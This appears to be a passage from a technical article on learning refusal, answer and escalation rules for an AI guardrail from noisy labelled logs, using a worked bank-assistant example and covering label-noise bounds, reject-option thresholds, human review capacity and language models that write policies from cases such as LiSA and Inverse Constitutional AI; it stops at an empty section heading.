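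As long as ρ is below 1/2, the factor 1 − 2ρ is positive, so a rule with a lower true error also has a lower expected disagreement. The best rule for the correct labels is therefore also the best for the noisy ones. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives this preserved order as the reason minimising errors on noisy labels can work. If ρ is exactly 1/2, every rule has an expected disagreement of 1/2. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, gives the example of setting each label by a fair coin toss, in which case nothing useful can be learned from the labels.

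Noisy labels make good rules harder to recognise. If two rules have true errors of 4% and 10%, and a fifth of the labels are flipped, they are expected to disagree with 22.4% and 26% of the labels, so the gap shrinks from 6 percentage points to 3.6. The number of cases needed to detect a gap grows roughly with the inverse square of its size. A flip rate of 20% therefore requires about 2.8 times as many cases as clean labels would, a rate of 40% about 25 times as many, and a rate of 45% about 100 times as many.

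In region 110 without the debt predicate, 70 of the 100 requests should be refused. If staff flipped 40% of the labels at random, the log would contain 54 refusals on average. There would be about an 18% chance that fewer than half of the recorded labels were "refuse", and a learner would then label the region "answer". With ten times as many requests, that chance would be well under 1%.

Biased labels, by contrast, can make the wrong rule fit best. Suppose staff never mark an acceptable request "refuse" but overlook 40% of the requests that should be refused. Of the 100 requests in region 110, 42 would then be labelled "refuse" and 58 "answer". The rule that best fits these labels answers all 100, including the 70 that should be refused. Collecting more labels with the same bias would not correct the rule.

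The same bias would do no harm in a region where every request should be refused, because 60% of the labels would still be "refuse". More generally, *Noise Tolerance under Risk Minimization* (2011) proves that uneven errors leave the best rule unchanged if each label is more likely to be right than wrong and the rule fits all the correct labels. It also gives a counterexample showing that uneven errors can change the best rule if that rule already makes mistakes. *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (2014) extends the proof to other ways of measuring error. So overlapping classes, which are already the harder problem, are also more vulnerable to bias.

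Real labelling errors are unlikely to be uniform. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), people relabelled prompts from WildGuardMix, a collection used to train safety classifiers. Their labels matched the originals for 72.5% of prompts, while 15.2% changed from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. Changes from safe to harmful were much more common among prompts written to disguise a harmful purpose (18.7%) than among the others (7.0%). The new labels may contain errors too, but a test that flips labels at random, such as the one Kim and colleagues ran on LiSA, does not show how well a system works when errors are concentrated in one kind of request.

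### How many cases do overlapping classes need?

When no rule separates the two classes, even the best rule makes mistakes. The learner therefore can't reject a rule for a single mistake on a training case, as it could if the classes were separable, and has to estimate and compare error rates instead.

Diochnos uses Hoeffding's inequality to limit how far a rule's training error is likely to be from its true error. For one rule and m independent cases, the chance that the two differ by at least ξ is at most 2e^(−2mξ²). The chance that at least one rule in H has a gap that large is at most |H| times that bound.

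Suppose every estimate is accurate to within ε/2. The rule with the lowest training error might be worse than it looks by ε/2, and the truly best rule might be better than it looks by ε/2. The learner's choice is then at most ε worse than the best rule. Setting ξ = ε/2 and requiring the total chance of failure to be at most δ gives

m ≥ (2/ε²) ln(2|H|/δ).

There are 3²⁰ possible conjunctions over 20 predicates. With ε and δ both at 0.05, the number of cases the bank needs is 2/ε², which is 800, times ln(2|H|/δ), which is about 25.66. That comes to about 20,500 cases, roughly 40 times the 500 that would be enough if some conjunction fitted perfectly. If the rule can be two conjunctions joined by "or", the bank needs about 38,000.

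Halving the target ε doubles the number of cases needed when the classes are separable but quadruples it when they overlap. Random label errors increase the number further, because the learner has to detect a gap of (1 − 2ρ)ε instead of ε, where ρ is the fraction of labels flipped. If a fifth of the labels are flipped, the requirement rises from 20,500 cases to about 57,000. The bank would need at least an upper limit for ρ to calculate this, and Diochnos shows how to estimate one from a separate set of examples.

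These are again worst-case numbers, and a bank with 2,000 cases may still be enough to learn a useful rule. Checking one finished rule takes far fewer cases. With |H| = 1 and ξ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality shows that about 740 new cases are enough to measure the rule's error to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. But those cases need reliable labels, because a rule that copies a labeller's bias will score well on labels with the same bias.

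### Why the best conjunction can be hard to find

Even with enough cases, finding the best rule may take too long. *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues, 2010) proves that even when some conjunction fits 99% of the cases, finding one that fits just 51% is NP-hard. If P ≠ NP, as is widely believed, no algorithm can do this efficiently for every possible set of cases. For comparison, either always refusing or always answering fits at least 50%.

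The same holds for any small positive number ε in place of the 1%. Even when a conjunction fits all but a share ε of the cases, the algorithm can't be guaranteed to do better than half by ε. This is true even if the algorithm may return a *halfspace*, a rule that adds up weights and refuses when the total reaches a threshold. Halfspaces include every conjunction ("R and O", for example, refuses when R + O is at least 2) and many other rules.

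The difficulty comes from where the exceptions are. The theorem allows them to be wherever they would mislead the algorithm most. Feldman and colleagues note that efficient algorithms for learning conjunctions exist when the exceptions are random label flips. A bank's exceptions probably fall between these two cases, because they have causes, such as a missing predicate or a confused labeller, but nobody chose them to defeat the algorithm.

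Practical solvers can also succeed because readable rules are short. *List Learning with Attribute Noise* (2020) describes the simplest method, which is to try every conjunction of at most k conditions and keep the one that agrees best with the labels. For n predicates, this takes on the order of n^k steps. With 20 predicates and at most three conditions, there are only 9,921 conjunctions. A computer could also test all 3.5 billion conjunctions over 20 predicates, but this would take longer.

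The number of possible rules grows quickly with the vocabulary. The 483 safety concepts that Oesterling and colleagues use give about 467,000 conjunctions of up to two conditions and about 150 million of up to three. Joining several conjunctions with "or" multiplies the possibilities again, which is why CORELS needs its bounds and RIPPER uses a greedy search. Either method may still find a good rule in a particular log, but the hardness result means that no one can promise a fast solution for every log.

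### Rules that tolerate exceptions

A learner that requires complete and consistent rules cannot succeed in region 110. If the rules cover the region, they also cover 30 requests that should be answered, so they are inconsistent. If they leave it uncovered, they miss 70 refusals, so they are incomplete. Sequential covering would reach "R and O and not P" and have no predicates left to add.

Giving the learner more predicates could make the rule worse, because the learner would use any of them, relevant or not, to exclude the last few answered cases. It would also have to reproduce every label error in the log.

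Pruning relaxes the demand by testing each condition on cases that the algorithm did not use to choose it. Suppose RIPPER sets aside a third of the log for pruning, including 23 refusals and 10 answers from region 110. From the other two thirds, it has grown the rule "R and O and not P and the message contains 'now'", which covers no answers in those two thirds. Among the cases set aside, the rule covers 4 refusals (p) and 2 answers (n), so it scores 0.33 on RIPPER's measure, (p − n)/(p + n). Without the condition about "now", the rule covers all 23 refusals and 10 answers and scores 0.39, so RIPPER deletes the condition.

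If the last condition had been "not D", the rule would have covered about 22 refusals and 1 answer and scored 0.91, so RIPPER would have kept the condition. Pruning therefore allows a rule to have some exceptions but can still keep a condition that helps on other cases. Pruning cannot detect a bias that affects both parts of the log.

*Minimum description length* is another way to decide how many exceptions to accept. It extends the bit count that RIPPER uses to decide when to stop, choosing the rules that minimize the total bits needed to state the rules and identify their exceptions. The bank's original rule has 30 exceptions among 1,000 requests, and specifying which 30 takes about 191 bits. Adding the debt condition, "not D", reduces the exceptions to 4, which take about 35 bits. If a condition names one of 20 predicates and states whether it must be true or false, it takes log₂ 40, or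 about 5 bits, so adding the debt condition reduces the total by about 150 bits.

Eliminating one of the last four exceptions would save only about 8 bits. A separate rule with four conditions would add about 21 bits, so the learner would not add one to eliminate a single exception, or even two, which would save 16 bits. Eliminating three would save 25 bits, just enough to justify the rule.

This suits label errors, which rarely share a simple description. But the bit count, like CORELS's score, does not measure harm, so the learner would leave two exceptions without a rule even if they were the most dangerous requests in the log. Staff would have to write that rule by hand or give those cases extra weight before learning begins.

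## When should a rule hand a case to a person?

In region 110, the bank's program could refuse all 100 requests, answer them all, or escalate them to a compliance officer, who would read each one before deciding. An officer who was always right would prevent both kinds of error, but review costs money and makes the customer wait. The bank should therefore escalate only when the errors it expects to prevent would cost more than the review.

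### Putting a price on each outcome

Suppose the bank's managers assign a penalty of 10 to an unsafe compliance, 2 to an over-refusal and 1 to an escalation. Only the ratios between these penalties affect which action is best. For a request from a region with refusal rate η, the average penalty is 10η for answering, 2(1 − η) for refusing and 1 for escalating.

The program should answer when η ≤ 0.1, because the expected loss from answering, 10η, is then no greater than the loss of 1 from escalating. It should refuse when η ≥ 0.5, because the expected loss from refusing, 2(1 − η), is then also at most 1. It should escalate when η is between 0.1 and 0.5.

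| η | Answer | Refuse | Escalate | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 1 | answer |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 1 | escalate |
| 0.7 | 7.0 | 0.6 | 1 | refuse |

The program should refuse every request in region 110, where the refusal rate was 0.7. The labels there are mixed, but the 30 over-refusals cost 60 in total, while reviewing all 100 requests would cost 100. Where η is 0.3, most requests are acceptable, but unsafe compliance costs so much that answering them all is the worst choice. Without a reviewer, the bank would have to refuse them all, because answering costs less than refusing only when η is below 1/6.

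Write u for the cost of an unsafe compliance, v for an over-refusal and c for an escalation. The thresholds are then c/u and 1 − c/v, and there is room between them only if

c < uv / (u + v).

With the bank's costs, the limit is 20/12, or about 1.67. If a review cost more than that, the bank should never escalate, however mixed the labels were.

This type of rule goes back to Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). In that literature, to "reject" a case means to decline to classify it, not to refuse a request. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the version in which both errors cost 1. The program escalates when η lies between c and 1 − c, which is possible only if c is below 1/2. The paper also points out that the program only needs to know which of the three ranges η falls in, not its exact value. For example, the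 bank can refuse a region without finding out whether its refusal rate is 0.6 or 0.9, if both fall in the same range.

Escalation can also make a predicate useful even if that predicate would not change a two-way decision. For example, "mentions an amount" split region 110 into parts with refusal rates of 0.89 and 0.55. If the penalty for a review were 0.8 instead of 1, the refusal threshold would rise to 0.6. The program would then refuse the first part and escalate the second, for a total penalty of 54 instead of 60.

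### Certain, possible and boundary cases

Rough set theory, a branch of mathematics about classes that the available descriptions cannot define exactly, divides cases similarly. It first groups cases that have identical descriptions, like the bank's eight regions. The *lower approximation* of the class "refuse" contains every group in which all the cases are labelled "refuse", so these cases certainly belong to the class. The *upper approximation* contains every group with at least one case labelled "refuse", so these cases possibly belong. The *boundary* contains the groups that are in the upper approximation but not the lower. In the bank's log of 1,000 requests, regions 111 and 101 are in the lower approximation, region 110 is in the boundary, and the other five are outside the class.

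Applied strictly, this definition would send too many cases to the boundary. If one clerk mislabelled one question about a fund's fee, every question with that pattern would move there. Probabilistic versions therefore use two thresholds, α and β, on the share of cases in a group that belong to the class. In *Papers on three-way decisions and decision-theoretic rough sets (DTRS)*, the computer scientist Yao treats the resulting regions as decisions to accept, reject, or abstain and defer, and derives the thresholds from the costs of these decisions. For the bank, "accept" would mean accepting that a request belongs to the class "refuse", and its costs give α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, as before. The *Handbook of Rough Set Extensions and Uncertainty Models* (2026) applies the method to another bank's decision on whether to approve credit.

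A deferred decision need not go straight to a person. *Granular Computing and Sequential Three-Way Decisions* (Yao, 2013) describes a series of stages, each with more detailed information than the last. A doctor, for example, may treat some patients, send others home and order further tests for the rest. Only the undecided cases move on, and the last stage must produce a yes or a no. Yao suggests a higher α and a lower β at the early stages, so that the cruder information settles only the clearest cases.

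The bank could use such a stage to ask the customer a question before involving an officer. Suppose each question costs 0.1 and the program asks one for each of 100 requests it would otherwise escalate. If the replies settle 60 requests correctly, the total cost falls from 100 to 50 (10 for the questions and 40 for the remaining reviews). If they settle only five, it rises to 105. Yao concludes more generally that a sequence saves money when the early stages settle most cases and wastes it when most cases reach the last stage.

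### Signs of doubt in the rules

All of this requires a usable estimate of η. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) separates *ambiguity rejection* from *novelty rejection*. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) applies the first where the correct label is ambiguous and the second where there was little or no training data. Chow's thresholds deal with ambiguity. For a request unlike anything in the log, the bank has no refusal rate to compare with them, so it has to look for other signs that its rules are unreliable.

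One sign that a request should go to a person is that no rule covers it. The bank's current policy doesn't identify such requests, because its default, "otherwise answer", applies to everything the two refusal rules miss. To identify them, the bank would have to also learn rules for answering, drop the default, and escalate any request that neither set of rules covers.

A conflict between unordered rules is another sign that a case should go to a person. Miranda, Sardinha and Cerri (2019) propose avoiding such conflicts by limiting where new rules may apply, in *Preventing the Generation of Inconsistent Sets of Classification Rules*. Other learners resolve conflicts afterwards. For example, the unordered version of CN2 takes a weighted average of the conflicting rules' probabilities, according to *Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets* (2024).

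Averaging the rules' refusal rates can give the wrong answer. Suppose one rule refuses everything in region 110, where 70 of 100 cases should be refused, and another answers questions about debt, of which 2 in 30 should be refused. Weighted by number of cases, the average for a debt question is 72/130, or 55%, so the program refuses it. But all 30 debt cases in the log lie in region 110, where both rules cover them, and only 7% of them should be refused. The total penalty is 56 for refusing all 30, 30 for reviewing them, and 20 for answering them. Handing these cases to a person is better than averaging, but checking the labels of the cases that both rules cover is better still.

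The third sign is that the rule rests on few cases. Researchers call such rules *small disjuncts*. *Small Disjuncts*, a summary of work on the subject since 1989, gives an example from a voting data set. The smallest rules together covered 20% of the correctly classified test cases and more than 90% of the errors. Passing every case under those rules to a person would have caught most of the mistakes in that data set.

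With the bank's costs, a rule for answering needs many more supporting cases than a rule for refusing. If half the requests of some type should be refused, five in a row would all be labelled "refuse" only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). Five refusals without an exception are therefore reasonable evidence that η is at least 0.5. Evidence that η is at most 0.1 takes 29 answered cases without a refusal, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%.

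A harmful request may show none of these signs. Suppose somebody asks, "Write a message that will persuade my grandmother to add me to her account." The request asks for a text instead of a recommendation, concerns someone else's money and names no product, so its pattern is 000, the same as for "What is a bond?" If the bank has learned the rule "answer if not R" from several hundred ordinary questions, that rule covers the request, is supported by many cases and conflicts with no refusal rule.

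Each sign fails here for a different reason. A general rule covers far more than the cases it came from, so some rule nearly always applies. Rules can conflict only if the bank already has a refusal rule for something similar. The number of cases behind a rule measures how many requests share its conditions, not how closely those requests resemble the new one.

A program could compare the texts directly. *Automatic Rule Induction for Interpretable Semi-Supervised Learning* (2022) converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compares it with the training texts that carry the label the rule predicts. If none scores at least 0.8 for similarity, the program blocks the rule and abstains. This could catch the message to the grandmother, unless the log contains an innocent question about adding a relative to an account, which would have similar wording but a different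 purpose.

### Middle labels in guardrails

Some guardrails have a third label for doubtful content. *AEGIS* (2024), which describes a safety data set and models from Nvidia, introduced "Needs Caution" so that labellers would not have to call ambiguous content unsafe, which would get it blocked. An operator can then be defensive and block such content, or permissive and allow it. The instructions in *Aegis2.0* (2025) tell labellers to use the label when they are unsure whether a text is toxic or have too little context to decide. A reviewer would need to know which reason applied, because asking the user might supply missing context but would not settle what counts as toxic.

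However, no reviewer receives these cases. *Aegis2.0* converts the three labels into two before training, and counts "Needs Caution" as "safe" in all its reported experiments. According to *Lightweight Safety Guardrails Using Fine-tuned BERT Embeddings* (2024), one of the original project's three models treats "Needs Caution" as safe and the other two treat it as unsafe.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) defines its middle label, "controversial", as content whose harmfulness may depend on the context or the application. The Qwen team assigned this label mostly by using disagreement between models rather than between people. They split their training data into two halves. On each half they trained two models, one with extra safe examples and one with extra unsafe examples, and used both to label the other half. They labelled a case "controversial" when the two models disagreed.

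The label therefore shows that a model's verdict on a case changes with the mix of its training data. People might dispute some of those cases, but the procedure doesn't check whether they do. The report also contradicts itself. It finds that extra safe examples make a model more permissive, then describes the strict model as the one trained with extra safe examples.

Qwen3Guard has a strict mode, which counts "controversial" as "unsafe", and a loose mode, which counts it as "safe". The table shows results for the four-billion-parameter version on prompts from three benchmarks. The F1 score combines the share of flagged prompts that are unsafe with the share of unsafe prompts that the model flags, and a perfect score is 100.

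| Benchmark | Trained without the middle label | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 71.1 | 66.2 | 80.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 70.2 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
| Aegis | 86.1 | 90.9 | 75.3 |

The right mode gains 5 to 10 points and the wrong one loses 2 to 11, so an operator needs some labelled cases of its own to choose between them. The middle label is useful here as an adjustable standard, but all of an operator's doubtful prompts get the same treatment. The operator could instead escalate the "controversial" prompts to a person, after measuring what share of them it would want refused. If that share were 0.7, refusing them all would be the better choice given the bank's costs.

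Researchers can also remove doubtful cases from the data before training. *EXPGUARD* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail for finance, medicine and law. Three language models sorted each generated example into one of 13 categories of harm or "unharmful", and the researchers discarded the 4.8% of specialist examples on which no two models chose the same category. Some of these were not borderline, since three models could agree that a prompt was harmful but name three different harms. But the filter also removes examples that would have helped a guardrail learn which cases in its field are ambiguous.

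### When the reviewer is wrong

The thresholds of 0.1 and 0.5 assume a reviewer who never errs. Suppose instead that the officer decides wrongly in a share r of cases, whatever the correct label. Escalation then costs

1 + r × [10η + 2(1 − η)],

which is the review plus the officer's expected mistakes.

| Officer's error rate | Escalate when η is between |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10 and 0.50 |
| 5% | 0.11 and 0.38 |
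| 10% | 0.13 and 0.29 |
| 20% or more | never |

At an error rate of 10%, a region with η = 0.3 is no longer worth escalating, because the expected loss is 1.44 for review and 1.40 for refusal. At 20%, which might seem an acceptable error rate, the officer's mistakes cancel the benefit of review even where the rule is least certain.

Reviewers also do better on some requests than on others. *Learning to defer* is the branch of machine learning that takes this into account. For each training case, the learner receives the correct label and a person's decision. It then learns a rule and a condition for deferring to a person, and defers where the person's expected loss is lower than the rule's. Suppose two regions both have a refusal rate of 0.3, but officers err on 2% of requests in one and 25% in the other. Escalation then has an expected loss of about 1.09 in the first region and 2.10 in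 the second. The program should escalate requests from the first and refuse those from the second, although Chow's thresholds would treat them the same.

Learning when to defer requires correct labels from somebody other than the reviewer. If the bank uses the officer's own decisions as the correct labels, the officer's measured error rate is zero and the program learns to defer too much. For disputed standards, an independent label may not exist. The psychiatrists whom Jafari and colleagues studied disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where an operator would especially want an expert to decide. If three experts apply different standards, sending such a case to one of them makes the outcome depend on who is on duty.

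### Twenty thousand reviews a day

If an assistant receives a million requests a day and escalates 2% of them, its operator has 20,000 reviews to do each day. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) cites 600 to 800 items a day for a social media moderator. At that speed, 20,000 reviews would take 25 to 34 people, or 75 to 100 if three people judged each case independently, as the paper assumes for hate speech. Conversations with an assistant take longer to read than short posts. At five minutes each, one person could review 96 in an eight-hour shift, and the operator would need about 210 people.

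When there are too few reviewers, the operator should review the requests where a review saves the most. With the bank's costs and a reliable officer, a review saves 0.67 when η is 1/6, 0.4 when η is 0.3, and only 0.1 when η is 0.45. So the bank would first stop escalating the requests with η at 0.45, and refuse them instead. The operator can get the same effect by raising c in the formulas until the available staff can handle the number of escalations. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) proposes a method for operators who cannot assign costs to errors. The operator sets limits on how often the classifier may abstain, and the classifier works within them.

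The decision to hand a case to a person should also take delay into account. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (2025) cites earlier work on jointly choosing which posts to send for review and in what order, to balance wrong classifications against waiting time. On a social network, the harm from waiting depends on how many people view the post in the meantime. If an assistant withholds its reply until the review is over, the delay can harm only the customer, for whom a reply the next day may be as useless as a refusal.

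Hiring alone may not keep up with demand. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) shows that if the number of reviews grows by a constant percentage while capacity grows by a constant amount, demand eventually exceeds capacity, and one-off increases in staff delay this only a little. Suppose an operator has 20,000 reviews a day, growing by 5% a month, and can handle 30,000 a day, rising by 1,000 each month. Demand exceeds capacity in month 18. Doubling the initial capacity to 60,000 delays this to month 32, while halving the growth rate to 2.5% delays it to month 62.

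Learning from the reviews can slow the growth. If officers keep allowing debt questions, their decisions become new labelled cases, and a rule with the debt predicate can decide the next such question without an officer. These new cases come only from regions the program already marks as doubtful, so to find mistakes like the one about the grandmother, the bank would also have to check a random sample of requests that the program answered. Such checks still find rare problems slowly. If one answered request in 10,000 is harmful, a sample of 1,000 has less than a 10% chance of including any.

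In every review, a person also reads what a customer wrote to a machine, perhaps about debts or an illness. In a region with a refusal rate of 0.3, seven out of ten of those customers asked for nothing improper. If the bank raises the penalty for escalation by 0.5 to account for this intrusion, the range for escalation shrinks to refusal rates between 0.15 and 0.25, and the program refuses all requests in the region at 0.3 without review. This protects more customers' privacy but also denies more of them an answer they should have had. Hiding names and earlier messages from the officer would reduce the exposure but could remove the context that decides the case.

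The bank could instead ask customers whether they want a person to look at their request. *Learning with Rejection* gives a related example, a telephone system that abstains by transferring the caller to a customer representative. Asking first lets customers know who will read their message, and a question about investments could go to an adviser with authority to recommend a fund. Someone with a harmful purpose would probably say no, and the program could then refuse the request. But it would also refuse customers who had an acceptable question and did not want a stranger to read it.

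## Can a language model write the rules from the cases?

If officers keep allowing debt questions, a language model can find the pattern and put the exception into words. CLIPPER's model wrote its rules as code, but in most of the systems described here, one model writes the policy in ordinary language and another reads it to decide each new case. A prose policy can include a condition that nobody has defined as a predicate, such as "the money would come out of an investment". It is also harder to test than code, because the decision depends on the model that reads the policy as well as on the text.

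### Revising a draft by its mistakes

The usual method is a loop. A model applies a draft policy to labelled cases, a program groups the mistakes, and a model proposes a general rule, with exceptions, that would correct one group. The rule is checked against cases that the draft already decides correctly, then the model revises the draft and the loop repeats. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (Kim, Kim and Aizawa, 2026) describes the steps in detail. The task in that paper is to mark disease names and similar terms in medical abstracts, which human annotators do using long written guidelines.

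The bank could run the same loop on its log of 1,000 requests. The resulting draft, written in prose, refuses any request for a recommendation that concerns the user's own money or names a product. Its only mistakes are 30 over-refusals, all in region 110.

1. A program sorts the mistakes by the label the model gave and the correct label, then picks the largest group. The bank has only one group, the 30 over-refusals.
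2. The model compares these mistakes with cases it decided correctly and describes what separates them. It would probably notice that 28 of the 30 are about paying off debt.
3. The model turns this into one principle in the form IF, THEN, EXCEPT. The principle has to be general, and it has to state when it does not apply. For the bank, it might be: IF a request asks for a recommendation about the user's own money, THEN refuse, EXCEPT when the request is about paying off debt.
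4. The model rewrites the policy to include the principle. The prompt contains examples that the old version got right and tells the model not to change their outcome.
5. The model applies the new version to all the labelled cases. If the score has not improved, the program discards the revision and stops.

The model may not follow the instruction in step 4. Step 5 reruns the old cases but checks only the total score. Like the debt predicate, the bank's revision cuts the mistakes from 30 to 4, so the loop keeps it, even though the new policy answers two requests that the draft rightly refused. The bank would benefit from printing every case that changed from right to wrong, because an officer could read the two cases in a minute and narrow the exception.

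Picking the largest group first can also leave serious mistakes until last. If the draft answered seven dangerous requests as well, the loop would get to them only after the 30 over-refusals, and it might stop before then. The bank's penalties are 10 for answering a dangerous request and 2 for an over-refusal, so the seven add up to 70 and the 30 to 60, and the bank should start with the seven.

Kim, Kim and Aizawa revised their guidelines using 10 abstracts and scored the results on 100 others. The table gives F1 scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for a collection of disease names.

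| Model | Short task description | Human guidelines | Revised guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.56 |

Most of the improvement came from guidelines that people had already written. Across three collections, the revisions typically added 0.01 to 0.03. Gemini's gains were statistically significant on all three and DeepSeek's on none, while the evidence for GPT-5 was strongest on one. In the 10 abstracts, GPT-5's first revision cut missed terms of one type from 7 to 1 and corrected five terms of another type as a side effect. But revisions also led models to mark terms they should have left unmarked.

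Kim, Kim and Aizawa acknowledge that ten abstracts may be too few, because many kinds of mistake will not appear in them. Cost is a smaller obstacle. GPT-5's two rounds of revision on one collection cost about $4 and took 28 minutes.

### Principles from preference pairs

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier method that does not need a draft. In *constitutional AI*, a way of training assistants, a language model judges answers by a list of written principles called a constitution. The inverse method starts with pairs of answers and a record of which answer an annotator preferred, and searches for a short constitution that lets a model reproduce those choices.

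For example, the bank's staff might compare two replies to the £10,000 question, one that names a fund and one that explains the difference between saving and investing, and prefer the second. A model proposes several principles that could explain the choice, such as "select the response that does not name a product". After the model has done this for every pair of replies, a program groups similar principles and picks one at random from each group to keep.

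A model then tests each principle on every pair by stating which answer the principle favours, or that the principle is not relevant. The program discards principles that are wrong more often than right and ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones. The top few become the constitution. When Findeis and colleagues removed the testing and filtering, results got worse on all the data sets they tried. Models readily produce plausible principles, so much of the method's value comes from checking them against the data.

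*Inverse Constitutional AI* also shows that learned principles can override a model's own preferences, which matters to an operator with an unusual policy. Findeis and colleagues reversed every choice in a set of human preferences. Without a constitution, GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed choices. With constitutions learned from 65 pairs, it agreed with 66% of the choices on 65 new pairs, but still got about a third wrong. GPT-3.5-Turbo, given the same constitutions, did no better than chance. On the original preferences, a constitution made little difference because the models already agreed with most of them.

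A follow-up, *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (2025), groups similar pairs before the model proposes principles. It then shows the model three representative pairs at once, so that the principles are less tied to a single example.

It is hard to derive a refusal policy from preference pairs, because a preference shows only that one answer is better than another, not that either is acceptable. Staff might prefer a reply that names three funds with warnings to one that names a single fund without warnings, even though the bank's policy forbids both. The default settings also discard any principle that is relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs. If only one request in fifty should be refused, this cutoff would remove most principles about refusals unless the bank added more refused cases to the sample.

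A constitution that fits the choices also doesn't show why people made them. In data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers, the principle "select the response that is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" matched 57% of the choices it applied to. Presumably few visitors meant to reward excessive length. Findeis and colleagues note that several constitutions may fit the same data equally well, just as two rules fitted the bank's seven cases.

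*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) points out that a list of principles also fails to specify how the principles combine. "Give a useful answer" and "do not name a product" favour different replies to the £10,000 question, and the list does not settle which principle wins. The bank's rule does, because its "and" and "or" determine the result. The paper calls whatever turns the list into a decision its *executor*, and argues that researchers should evaluate the list and its executor together. Even after Clifford and colleagues refined the principles, different executors agreed only 78% of the time.

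### LiSA's broad and local policies

LiSA, Kim and colleagues' system, learns from decisions to ALLOW or REFUSE instead of from pairs. It keeps its original guardrail, a small, fast model, and gives it written policies. At the end of each simulated day, a larger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reads the mistakes reported that day and their corrected labels, then writes up to three *broad policies*, each with a recommended label. One of them permits sharing public activities, such as volunteer work, even if the person also has a related secret.

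A program merges policies from different days when their texts are similar enough. It keeps one of the existing statements word for word, so repeated rewriting cannot gradually change its meaning.

Broad policies work badly where similar cases have different labels, and refining them there can remove the most error that is otherwise unavoidable. LiSA therefore adds *local rules* in these regions. A program, rather than a language model, writes the rules. It groups similar cases, finds the groups that contain both labels, and fills in a template for each group with the features that differ between its allowed and refused cases. Kim and colleagues call these features pivots.

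One published pair of local rules is about telling other people that a man named Ben attended a public lecture. The first pivot is sensible. Allowed cases were mostly about public lectures and interfaith dialogue, while refused ones were mostly about fringe groups with radical beliefs. The second pivot is that "Emily expressed concern" in one case and "Sarah shared her growing fears" in another. This looks like an accident of wording, and a reviewer would probably delete it.

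When a new request arrives, the program retrieves up to five similar past cases, two local rules and two broad policies. The prompt instructs the guardrail to decide whether each item applies before choosing a label. Broad policies must first pass a reliability test, called a gate. If none passes and no local rule is relevant, the guardrail decides on its own, as it did before.

Local rules do not have to pass the gate, because it would often remove the exceptions they are meant to express. This leaves them exposed to labelling errors, since a group counts as mixed if it has at least one case of each label, and a single wrong label can therefore produce a local rule in a region that was not really mixed. However, the guardrail receives the number of cases that support and contradict the rule.

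### How much support does a policy need?

The gate should stop the guardrail from relying on a policy with too little evidence. If neither has been contradicted, a policy supported by one case has the same perfect accuracy as a policy supported by a hundred, so Kim and colleagues estimate a lower bound on each policy's reliability θ, the chance that it gives the correct label the next time the program uses it.

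Before seeing any evidence, Kim and colleagues treat every value of θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After s supporting cases and c contradictions, θ follows a Beta(1 + s, 1 + c) distribution. The policy's score is the *δ-quantile* of this distribution, the value that θ falls below with probability δ. They set δ at 0.05, so θ is higher than the score with 95% probability.

The calculation is simple when there are no contradictions. The probability that θ is below x is then x^(s + 1). Setting this equal to δ gives

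score = δ^(1/(s + 1)).

For one supporting case, the score is √0.05, or about 0.22. For ten, it is the eleventh root of 0.05, or about 0.76. LiSA uses a broad policy only if its score is at least 0.55.

| Supports | Contradictions | Score | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.22 | no |
| 4 | 0 | 0.549 | no |
| 5 | 0 | 0.61 | yes |
| 6 | 1 | 0.53 | no |
| 7 | 1 | 0.57 | yes |
| 10 | 0 | 0.76 | yes |

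Kim and colleagues prove an upper bound on the expected error of any policy that passes. If the threshold is τ, then either θ is at least τ and the error is at most 1 − τ, or θ is below τ, which has a probability of at most δ. The expected error is therefore at most (1 − τ) + δ. With the default settings, this bound is 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.50, the error rate of a coin toss. A typical policy should do much better. For example, a policy with five supports and no contradictions has an expected error of 1/7, or about 14%.

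LiSA allows different thresholds for ALLOW and REFUSE, which the bank would need. Given its penalties, the bank should answer only when the refusal rate is at most 0.1, so an ALLOW policy should be at least 90% reliable, while a REFUSE policy needs only 50%. With no contradictions, an ALLOW policy would then need 28 supports and a REFUSE policy four. Kim and colleagues do not show that LiSA's separate thresholds control the two kinds of error. In their simulations, the policies that survived usually had high scores, so changing the thresholds revealed little.

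A more basic problem is that a report can count as support for a policy unrelated to it. The larger model reads all of a day's reports together, and each new policy starts with one support for every report that has the policy's label. Suppose the bank receives ten reports in a day, nine about over-refusals and one about an unsafe answer. An ALLOW policy on debt would start with nine supports and one contradiction, enough to pass, even if only two of the reports were about debt. Merging two policies also adds their counts, even when both came from the same day's reports, so one report can count more than once. An operator could fix both problems by counting a report toward a policy only if the policy applies to it, and only once.

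### What the LiSA tests measured

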